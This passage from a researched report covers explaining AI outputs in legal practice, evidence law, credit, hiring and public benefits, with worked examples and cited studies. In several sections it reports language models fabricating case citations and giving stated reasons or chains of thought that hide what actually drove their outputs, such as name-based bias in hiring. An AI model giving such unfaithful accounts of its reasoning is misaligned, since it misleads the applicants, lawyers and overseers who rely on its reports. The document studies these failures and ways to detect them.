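beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the study behind those figures seems to cover older versions of the products. A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, gave 200 US research questions to three smaller legal tools and ChatGPT in July 2025. The AI products' weighted scores for accuracy, sources and presentation ranged from 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal tools, at about 80%, but scored six points lower for its sources. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Neither Lexis nor Westlaw took part, and vendors could withdraw before publication, so the results may overstate how well the industry's tools perform.

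A model with a good average score can still invent cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) checked more than 8,000 citations in legal documents drafted by eight generations of free ChatGPT models. About 25% were fabricated in the GPT-3.5 period. The rate fell to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At that rate, a document with 20 citations has about a three-in-four chance of containing at least one fabrication, if the errors are independent. These figures include only cases that don't exist or whose name and reference don't match, so they miss real cases that don't support the point. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and current models may be better or worse.

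Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Appellate courts have responded with fines, orders to pay fees and referrals to the bar. Paying for a specialist tool is not a defence. beSpacific reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. In 933 of the tracked matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) explains that this error is harder to catch than a non-existent case, which a reader can dismiss once a search finds nothing, because the reader has to read and analyse a real case to discover that it does not support the claim.

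### Why a link serves better than a score

An attribution method might give paragraph 14 of an opinion a score of 0.4. A lawyer can't use that number in a brief, and it could be the same even if a higher court had since overruled the opinion. A link to paragraph 14 lets her read it, see which court wrote it and when, and look up how later courts treated it. The court will judge her argument by what the paragraph says, so it hardly matters to the brief whether the paragraph influenced the model's answer.

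*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an answer can look well sourced while using the wrong type of authority, the wrong date, the wrong court or too broad a reading. A useful display therefore puts the court, the date, the later history and the exact passage beside the link for each claim. It can't show contrary cases that the tool failed to find, so the lawyer has to search for those separately.

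Software can do some of the checking. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) asked models whether 3,396 claims about New York court opinions were supported by the text, contradicted by it or absent from it. The best models were right up to 97% of the time and had more trouble detecting missing support than contradiction. At that accuracy, a check of 40 citations has about a 70% chance of at least one mistake. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of them, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It caught only 52.8% of wrong page references, which is another reason for lawyers to read the cited passages themselves.

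Models also tend to choose an authority when none fits. Demir used a test that hides a court's short summary of a cited case and offers five possible summaries. He added "none of these" to every item, and in 1,670 of the 5,314 items he replaced the correct summary with a similar summary of another case. Six language models picked a summary instead of "none of these" in 38% to 86% of the altered items. They were mostly inexpensive models at low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may do better.

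Demir also tested decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong summary in 30% of the altered items but rejected the right one in 26% of the unaltered ones. Suppose a firm checks 100 citations and the right authority is missing for 20. Jev would accept about 6 unsupported citations and unnecessarily send 21 good ones to a lawyer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the language models, would accept about 8 unsupported citations and send fewer than 7 good ones. Jev is probably the better choice for a court filing, because an unnecessary check takes a few minutes, while a wrong citation can lead to a sanction. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model gave the same answer halved its wrong citations.

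### Predicting and drafting judgments

A model that predicts how a court will decide can be accurate for reasons no lawyer would accept. Much of the research on this uses judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which set out the facts in numbered paragraphs. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, trained models to select the paragraphs behind a prediction and compared their selections with paragraphs the court had cited and, for a small sample, those a legal expert had marked. The task proved very difficult for the models.

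Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found one likely cause: their models had learned to use details that predict the outcome but have no legal relevance. For example, if most of the training cases against one country ended in a violation, a model could treat the country's name as evidence. The researchers asked an expert to identify such details and trained the models to ignore them. The passages the models relied on then matched the expert's marks better.

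However, experts are an imperfect standard. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), Xu, Santosh and colleagues had two human rights lawyers mark the same cases and found only weak agreement between them. A model that departs from one lawyer's marks may still match how another lawyer would mark the case. Comparing the model with lawyers' marks is also a test of plausibility, so a court or law firm should also test directly whether the country's name affects the prediction, by changing only the name and running the model again.

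Another difficulty with general-purpose language models is that their training data may include the judgment. Demir tested for this by removing case names and citations from his items, and concluded that models have learned much of the case law but don't depend on it to choose a summary. Predicting an outcome could be different, since a model may simply reproduce the result from its training data. A fair test of such a tool should use cases decided after its training ended, with the facts as the parties presented them. The facts in a published judgment may reveal the result, because the court already knew its decision when it wrote them.

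For a draft judgment, the judge needs each finding linked to the evidence and each rule linked to its authority. Attribution is less important, but it can help the judge check for omissions. For example, a tenant's main defence might be that the landlord had accepted late rent for years. If removing that defence from the file never changes the draft, the judge knows to reread it.

### Why a similar case may not be a precedent

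In common-law systems, a court that decides a case also sets a rule that lower courts must follow when the same question comes up. Suppose an appeal court held a landlord liable for a tenant's fall on a dark staircase because the landlord knew that the light was broken. Later, another tenant falls on a dark staircase, but nobody had told her landlord that the light was broken. The landlord's lawyer will *distinguish* the earlier case, which means accepting its rule but arguing that it doesn't cover the new case because the facts differ.

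The lawyer's argument that the first landlord would have won if he had not known resembles a counterfactual explanation. A firm can make that change in a model's input and see whether the prediction switches. If it does, the test shows that knowledge affects the model's prediction, but not that it matters in law. To show that, the lawyer has to find the part of the opinion where the court made knowledge a condition of liability. A model might also switch its prediction when the staircase becomes a lift, but a court would reject that distinction unless some rule treats lifts differently.

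Retrieval by similarity can miss the most useful precedent. A search for the staircase case will favour opinions about stairs, lights and falls, including some from other states and some that later courts have overruled. The precedent needed might concern an icy path that a landlord had been warned about. Magesh and colleagues point out that the applicable rule can differ by place and period, and that a rule with similar wording may apply only under special conditions. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, generated answers differed substantially from experts' answers, especially when the two drew on different relevant cases.

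Similar cases are useful to a lawyer if the tool shows which facts match, which differ and what the court said about each, rather than a similarity score. The tool should also show cases that went the other way. For example, a lawyer who sees only five cases that tenants won might infer a pattern and miss that five other tenants lost because the landlord had no warning.

### What an opposing party needs to contest a machine's output

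In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule also covers experts who rely on AI. The rules are less clear when no expert testifies. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. No evidence rule directly prevents such testimony.

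Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to such evidence, but its progress has stalled. In May, the committee revised the draft but decided not to seek a new round of public comment (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). It scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule, if it survives, would not take effect for more than three years.

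The rule's critics disagree with one another. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that a trial lawyers' association feared the original version would apply to routine evidence such as location data, while the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI. Others worried about the cost of experts for poorer litigants. This objection is serious, but without the rule a poorer defendant may face untested AI evidence and have to pay an expert to challenge it.

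Bellin would instead extend the rule against hearsay to AI statements. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and its exceptions would help courts decide which AI statements to admit. According to Furman, the committee doubts this approach because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

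Whatever happens to the rule, the committee's draft note is a good list of what an opponent needs to know. It covers whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, what records the system keeps and deletes, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have access. It also covers whether the opponent has enough information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would disclose.

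An employer accused of harassment might offer a model's conclusion that 4,000 emails contain no hostile language. An attribution for one email would hardly help the employee. She needs the emails, the instructions, the exact version of the model and every run, including those the employer discarded. Her expert could then give the model 200 other emails that people have already judged hostile. If it misses 30, its finding no hostile language in the 4,000 is much weaker evidence. Her expert could also run a disputed email 20 times. If the model labels it hostile in 11 runs, she can use those runs against the employer much as she would use a witness's inconsistent statements. The draft note anticipates this kind of attack. The employer has to save everything she needs when it runs the model, because the vendor may have replaced the model by the time of the trial.

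### Judges who use AI

Guidance for judges is clearer about responsibility than about explanation. In July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance that warned against delegating core judicial functions to AI. Demir notes that California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output. The tracker he cites already includes errors in judges' own orders. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) reports on three judges who spoke at a conference held by Everlaw, a legal software company. The account favours practical rules for judges' staff over blanket bans and treats human judgement and final accountability as non-negotiable.

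A judge can do this by writing down a provisional view before opening the model's draft, then reading every authority the draft cites. A fluent explanation from the model would be a poor substitute for either step, since the model can write one for whichever side its draft supports.

### One flagged clause in a contract

Suppose a law firm's client is buying software for £300,000, plus £1,000 a month for support. One clause limits the supplier's liability to "the Fees for the three months before the claim". Near the start, the contract defines "Fees" as only the monthly support charge, so the most the client could recover is £3,000. The firm's model flags the clause as high risk, and the reviewing lawyer tests the flag by changing the contract and running the model 20 times on each version.

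| Version of the contract | Runs that flag the clause |
|---|---|
| Original, three months' fees | 18 of 20 |
| Nine months' fees | 7 of 20 |
| Twelve months' fees | 5 of 20 |
| Three months' fees, with an exception for data breaches | 16 of 20 |

Each call uses 20,000 tokens of contract and instructions and 500 of output, so the 80 calls cost about $14.40 at the earlier prices. The tests show that the number of months affects the model's answer. They don't show whether an exception for data breaches does, because the drop from 18 to 16 could easily be chance.

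Raising the limit to twelve months' fees is a valid counterfactual, because the model then usually stops flagging the clause. But it would be bad advice, because the limit would rise only to £12,000, leaving the client with almost no protection on a £300,000 purchase. The model evidently gives too little weight to the definition, and the lawyer can see this only by reading the definition and the clause together. She should rewrite the definition, however the model responds to a change in the number of months.

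The people around the table need different things:

| Family | Reviewing lawyer | Client | Opposing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The words behind the flag, linked to the clause and its definitions | Rarely useful | Useful only in a later dispute about the review itself |
| Counterfactual | Tested changes, which she checks against the law and the client's needs | What each proposed wording would let the client recover | The wording the client proposes, without the test results |
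| Similar cases | Earlier clauses, and how the parties or a court resolved them | A summary of what suppliers usually accept | Published cases or standard terms that support the proposal |
| Natural language | A first note that she corrects | Her advice in plain words, with the £3,000 limit stated | A short reason for the change |

The supplier should not see the model's explanation during negotiations. If the supplier learned that the model usually accepts nine months' fees, it would know how little to offer. Earlier clauses may also come from other clients' confidential contracts, so the firm must check what it may reuse, even internally. If the client later sues the firm for missing the definition, the record of the tests will matter because it shows what the lawyer knew when she gave her advice.

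### Whether a sound justification is enough

Lawyers disagree about whether it matters how a model reached its output if the reasons offered for it are good. One side points out that the law already works this way with people. An appeal court reviews a judge's written reasons and doesn't ask what first made the judge favour one party. Juries in most American trials give no reasons, and a federal evidence rule bars jurors from testifying about their deliberations when someone challenges the verdict. On this view, once a lawyer or judge has checked every fact and authority, a hidden fault in the model can no longer do harm. In the example of the flagged contract clause, the £3,000 limit is a real problem even if the model flagged the clause because of its typeface.

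The other side replies that in a close case the law allows more than one result, and a model can write sound reasons for any of them. Suppose the sentencing range is two to four years, and a model recommends three years for one defendant and three and a half for another who differs only in nationality, with careful reasons each time. Each sentence is lawful on its own, and an appeal court reading one judgment would find nothing wrong. The unfairness appears only when someone changes the nationality and runs the same file again, so checking the reasons can't expose it.

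The law on juries also gives this side some support. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that excluding evidence of jurors' racially biased statements under the rule on jurors' testimony had violated a defendant's right to a fair trial. Courts usually accept a verdict without knowing how the jury reached it, but the Court made an exception for evidence of racial bias.

The draft note to Rule 707 takes a position between the two for evidence. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. That party may still be able to show reliability with an expert who describes the system's training and with validation studies that show a low error rate. A persuasive explanation written by the model would not meet that standard.

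The best guide to which side is right seems to be how much discretion the decision allows. When a lawyer can check an answer completely, as with a citation or the arithmetic of a liability limit, a sound justification is enough. When several outcomes are lawful, as with a criminal sentence or the amount of damages, a court should not use a model's recommendation until someone has tested the model on many case files, changing only legally irrelevant details. The parties as well as the judge should get the test results, since a defendant can't tell from a single case whether such details affect the model's recommendations.

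## Choosing explanations for credit, hiring and public services

When a bank, an employer or a benefits office turns someone down, the case seldom reaches a court. The person gets a letter and must use it to decide whether to correct a mistake, apply again or challenge the decision. Unlike the organisation, she has only her own file, without the model or other people's files. Partly for that reason, the law is more specific in these areas about what an explanation must contain.

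### What European law gives a refused applicant

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The right is strongest for decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

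The leading ruling on this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that heard the case, the information the agency sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

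The Court held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the system's complexity did not excuse the lack of an explanation. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. The ruling therefore allows a counterfactual explanation but does not require one. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

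The words "actually applied" arguably make faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible self-explanation that doesn't match what the model did would not meet it. The agency also has to explain the difference if it gave CK one result and the phone company another.

An expert in the Austrian case wanted the agency to disclose a year of other people's scores so that CK could check whether it had applied the same rule throughout. The Court was more cautious about disclosing other people's data and trade secrets. A company that wants to protect such material must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

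A bank might try to avoid the GDPR right by having an employee approve every refusal. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive makes this harder. Its Article 18(8), as reproduced by Lawplayer, applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask for human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic. EU countries have had to apply the directive's rules since 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023), so courts have had no time to interpret them.

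The EU AI Act's *Article 86* also covers hiring and public benefits, but it is unclear when it starts to apply. The original date was 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date for high-risk systems in employment and essential services is 2 December 2027. According to another firm's summary, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, the right to an explanation may therefore have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in the postponed part, so the right may not cover any system until December 2027. Lenders gain little from the delay, because the GDPR and the credit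 directive already bind them. The delay matters more to employers and public offices where a person makes the final decision.

### What a US notice must contain

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders that ticking reasons on this list is enough only if those reasons are specific and the principal ones for the refusal. If a model refused an applicant because of two missed payments, "insufficient income" would be the wrong reason to give, even if the applicant's income was low.

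The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists an earlier circular on complex algorithms as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and the web page for the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) is now labelled "Content has been archived". Neither step changes the Act, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons, but they have less official guidance on what counts as specific when they use a model to make the decision.

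Job applicants are entitled to less explanation than credit applicants because the credit law covers only lenders. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers, landlords and anyone else who rejects a person because of a credit or background report to send a notice. The notice includes the name of the agency that supplied the report and instructions for disputing it, but not the employer's reason for the rejection.

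### One refused loan, explained four ways

Suppose someone applies for a loan of $8,000. Her file shows an income of $3,000 a month, debt payments of $1,200 a month, two missed payments in the past year and eight months in her current job. It also includes a letter about why she wants the money. The lender's language model recommends refusal in 18 of 20 runs, and the lender refuses.

To compute an attribution, the lender divides the file into four parts: the debts, the missed payments, the job and the letter. It keeps her income fixed. To remove a part, it substitutes the average for all applicants or, for the letter, a neutral one. The model recommends refusal in 2 of 20 runs when all four parts are replaced, so the Shapley values divide the rise in the refusal rate from 0.10 to 0.90 among the parts. Running each of the 16 combinations of original and replaced parts 20 times takes 320 calls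 and costs $7.68 at the earlier price. The lender then tests one change to each part.

| Part of the file | Shapley value | Tested change | Refusals after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments of $1,200 a month | 0.45 | $750 a month | 3 of 20 |
| Two missed payments | 0.30 | One missed payment | 8 of 20 |
| Eight months in the job | 0.05 | Three years | 17 of 20 |
| Letter | 0 | No letter | 18 of 20 |

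The attribution can supply the reasons for the US notice. The lender should leave out the numbers and write, "Your debt payments are too high for your income, and you missed two payments in the past year." The order of the reasons may depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with, though. For scoring systems, the official commentary on the US rules accepts a comparison with the average applicant or with applicants who only just passed. The lender should choose one comparison and use it for everyone, so that it can't pick whichever produces the most convenient reasons.

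The counterfactual for the debts is the best guide to a new application. With debt payments of $750 a month, the model would have recommended approval in 17 of 20 runs, and lower debts also make it easier for her to repay. The tested change to the missed payments is useful if one of them was the phone company's error, because she can see that correcting it might change the result and ask the lender to decide again. But the model would still recommend refusal in 8 of 20 runs, so the lender can't promise approval, and a person should decide a case that close.

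Showing the applicant similar cases would expose other customers' finances, so the lender should give her at most a group figure. Three earlier refusals might help her show that the lender had treated her differently, but under the Court's ruling the lender should give those to the regulator or a court instead.

The model's self-explanation might be, "High existing obligations and a limited employment history leave little room for repayment." A loan officer would probably accept that, but the notice would contain a false reason, because changing the applicant's time in her job to three years made almost no difference to the model's output. She might wait two years before applying again instead of paying off her debts.

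### Whether the rules ask for the impossible

*Position*, a paper by Guo, Wu and Yiu for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compares six regulatory frameworks and argues that current methods can't meet the explanation rules for financial systems built on language models. The three call present practice "regulatory compliance theater" and want either fundamental advances in interpretability or limits on where firms may use these models.

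Part of their case is that exact Shapley values take too much computation. That is true if every token is a part, because a 500-token application needs about 10¹⁵⁰ versions, too many to run. But no rule described above requires a score for every token. The four parts of the loan file needed 16 versions, and those parts already match the reasons a notice would give.

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, show that grouping also works for much longer financial texts. They had ChatGPT-5.2 rate the risk described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10, and they treated everything under one heading as a single part. A typical report has five headings for risks, so the calculation needs 32 versions of the text. For Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report, which has about 20 pages on risks under six headings, the calculation took 9.73 seconds on average. The bank, which collapsed in March 2023,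 scored 10. Credit risks accounted for 4.04 points, market and liquidity risks for 2.75, and general risks for 0.22.

The speed is convincing, but the score is less so because Wells Fargo, which did not collapse, also scored 10, and the model may have learned about Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in training. Grouping also loses detail. The "credit risks" group covers several pages and would be far too vague an explanation for a refused borrower.

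Chen and Guo also prove that a phrase can't have a negative Shapley value if it doesn't lower the model's score, whatever else the text contains. Lenders can use this result as a check. If exact Shapley values for a loan file show that missed payments lowered the chance of refusal, then missed payments must lower the model's predicted chance of refusal in at least some versions of the file, and the lender should find out why.

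Guo and colleagues have a better case against LIME and chains of thought. Lenders can detect LIME's unstable rankings by repeating the calculation, but some applicants will then have no stable ranking to put in a notice. On chains of thought, they cite experiments in which only 1 of 426 biased outputs mentioned the feature that had caused the bias. Like the earlier work by Turpin and by Chen, this is a good reason not to copy a model's stated reasons into a notice, but a lender may still be able to find the principal reasons by testing the file. The paper seems right about untested explanations but too pessimistic about the rules as a whole.

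### Using a language model to write the letter

Many lenders use a conventional statistical model to make credit decisions and would like a language model only to explain them. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested this on about 39,000 past loans with 24 features each. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each feature, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They then asked three language models to rank the features behind individual predictions.

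When the prompt contained the correct ranking, the language models copied it with only one error in 3,000 outputs. The error was a feature called "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" when the real one covered two years. In a refusal letter, that mistake could lead someone to dispute a late payment the lender had never counted. The models only had to return a list, so the test doesn't show how accurately they would turn a ranking into prose. They may be less accurate at that, since Hong and Roth found poor results with rewritten attributions.

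Without the ranking, the language models did badly. They saw the applicant's data, the predicted risk and whether the borrower had repaid, and had to name the four most important features. The table shows the average share of the four that they got right.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
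| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Choosing four of the 24 features at random would get 16.7% right, so several of these results are worse than chance. The language models probably named features that usually matter in lending rather than those that affected these two systems' outputs. Newer language models may guess better, but they would still be guessing without access to the system. A lender should compute the reasons first and put them into fixed sentences. If it lets a language model write the letter, it should check every feature, number and period against the computed reasons.

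Staff also need explanations in terms they understand. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed twenty finance professionals, mostly in Europe, and asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. Many treated accuracy and compliance as requirements that a system must meet before they considered anything else. Ease of understanding often determined whether anyone used the system. One interviewee had shown SHAP plots to a business team and reported, "The business would not understand it." The interviewee then sorted the features by hand into those that raised the result, those that lowered it and those with a more complicated effect.

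Another interviewee used language models to make Shapley values easier to read, while a third stressed constant manual checking. These accounts cover what bank staff find useful, and none of the twenty interviewees spoke as a refused customer. One did suggest that such a customer might be told "no, because your balance is too low". That reason is specific, and the lender can easily test whether it is true.

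### What hiring audits find that stated reasons leave out

A language model used in hiring can give a polite, specific reason for rejecting almost any candidate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that language models can infer a candidate's race or sex from details such as their college, and that this can bias the models' decisions. The models' chains of thought did not reveal this bias. Instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in simple tests, failed when the researchers added realistic details about the job. Employers therefore can't rule out discrimination by reading the reasons a model gives.

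The usual alternative is to change only the name on a résumé. Mohammadi and colleagues report an audit of this kind that used more than 500 résumés. The systems favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of comparisons and names associated with women in only 11.1%. In some comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage every time. These figures show how often one group was favoured, but not by how much. The systems rank résumés using embeddings and give no reasons, so comparing names was the only way to see the bias.

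An employer can run its own audit. Suppose it takes 400 old résumés, makes two copies of each that differ only in the name, and asks the model whether to invite the candidate. In 352 pairs the answer is the same for both names. In 34 pairs the model invites only the candidate with the first name, and in 14 only the candidate with the second. If the names made no difference, chance would split those 48 pairs about evenly. The test statistic is

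z = (34 − 14) / √(34 + 14) ≈ 2.9

A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 audits. The 800 calls would cost about $19 at the earlier price. The model might have given every rejected candidate a sensible reason, such as too little management experience. That reason might have played a part in the decision, but it would leave out the effect of the name.

A college or a hobby can reveal much the same information as a name, so removing names from applications doesn't prevent bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) therefore tests anonymised résumés that contain subtle social and cultural markers. It asks for each verdict both alone and after an explanation of two or three sentences, to see whether asking for reasons changes the bias. Employers should make the same comparison, because a model that has to write reasons first may make different decisions. For the same reason,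 the audit has to use the same prompt as the real system.

If an audit finds bias, an employer that has the model's weights may be able to reduce it. In the 2025 study, researchers found the directions in the model's activations that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them. This usually brought the bias below 1%, and always below 2.5%.

A rejected candidate can't audit 400 résumés, so the employer should give the audit results to the regulator or publish them. New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The candidate needs to know which requirement she failed and what the employer found in her application. If the employer tells her that the job needs a forklift licence and that it found none, she can point to the licence on page two of her application. When several requirements were in doubt, a counterfactual can also show whether the licence alone would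 have got her an interview.

### Letting the model extract facts and a simple rule decide

Many of these difficulties arise because a language model makes the decision. The model could instead read the documents and fill in a form, leaving the decision to a rule that anyone can follow. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a similar design for reasoning problems. A language model translates the problem into formal terms and an ordinary program solves it, so the steps shown are the ones the program took.

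Public benefits suit this design because the law already lists the conditions. Suppose a city pays a housing allowance to residents who earn less than €1,800 a month and spend over 30% of it on rent. A language model reads an applicant's payslip and lease and extracts an income of €1,950 and a rent of €600. The program rejects her application, and the refusal letter states the limit, her extracted income and the payslip it came from. She notices that the payslip includes a one-off €300 bonus. If the rules exclude bonuses, her income is €1,650 and she qualifies. She can find this mistake without an attribution or any knowledge of how the model works.

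The same approach works for the refused loan. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 100 points and approves anyone who ends with at least 40. It takes off one point for each percent of income that goes on debts, 15 for each missed payment and 5 for less than a year in a job. The applicant loses 40 points for her debts, 30 for two missed payments and 5 for her short time in her job, which leaves her with 25. She can work out two counterfactuals without a search or repeated runs: removing one wrongly recorded missed payment would bring her to 40, and so would cutting her debt payments to $750 a month.

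Simple rules can predict less accurately than complex models. In Geng and colleagues' loan data, XGBoost separated good borrowers from bad ones better than logistic regression did. At its best cut-off, XGBoost would have rejected a share of defaulters about 40 percentage points higher than its share of good borrowers, compared with 29 points for logistic regression. A lender that chooses the less accurate model will refuse more people who would have repaid, or lend to more who won't. The loss isn't always this large, and Evite and colleagues cite work in which some readable financial models performed very well.

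The design also moves some of the opacity to the extraction step. If a model extracts each of ten facts correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten are right in only about 82% of files (0.98¹⁰). The organisation should therefore show applicants the extracted facts before it decides, with a link to the source of each one. It should also run its name audit on this step. If changing the name never changes the extracted facts, and the rule uses only those facts, the name can't affect the decision.

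A form also leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. The loan applicant's letter might explain that she missed both payments while in hospital, but the scorecard has no place for that. A loan officer could consider it, so the lender needs a way to send such cases to a person. In hiring, the design works for licences and qualifications but less well for judging whether someone's experience is impressive.

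For benefits with fixed conditions, this design is clearly better than a language model that recommends a decision and explains it afterwards. A lender should try it first and measure the loss of accuracy on its own loans. If the loss is too large, the lender can keep the extraction step and use a model such as XGBoost with computed attributions. Those attributions at least refer to a fixed list of facts that the applicant can check.

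### Whether an explanation shows that a decision was wrong

Some lawyers object that technical explanations describe what led to a refusal but don't justify it, while a legal challenge is about whether the refusal was justified. A refused applicant who learns that her debts contributed 0.45 to the result still doesn't know whether the law and the lender's own policy allowed the refusal.

The objection is weakest when a decision relies on wrong facts. The applicant with the phone company's error needs only to learn that the missed payment counted against her. The ruling in CK's case also treats the explanation as a way to contest a decision, not as proof that the decision was wrong. Sometimes, though, an explanation does reveal the fault. If changing only an applicant's nationality turns a refusal into an approval, she has strong evidence of discrimination.

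As with race in the law-school example, the opposite result would prove much less, because the system may still rely on something closely linked to nationality, such as a postcode. The objection is stronger when every fact is right but the rule is unreasonable. A lender could faithfully explain that it refuses everyone who has changed jobs in the past year, but the applicant would still need to know why it has that rule and whether job changes predict missed payments.

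An organisation that refuses someone should therefore tell them the facts it used, the reasons it has tested, the rule or policy it applied, and whom they can ask to change the decision. It should give the regulator the audits and the comparisons with other applicants. If the organisation can't state a rule that supports the refusal, explaining the model better won't provide one.
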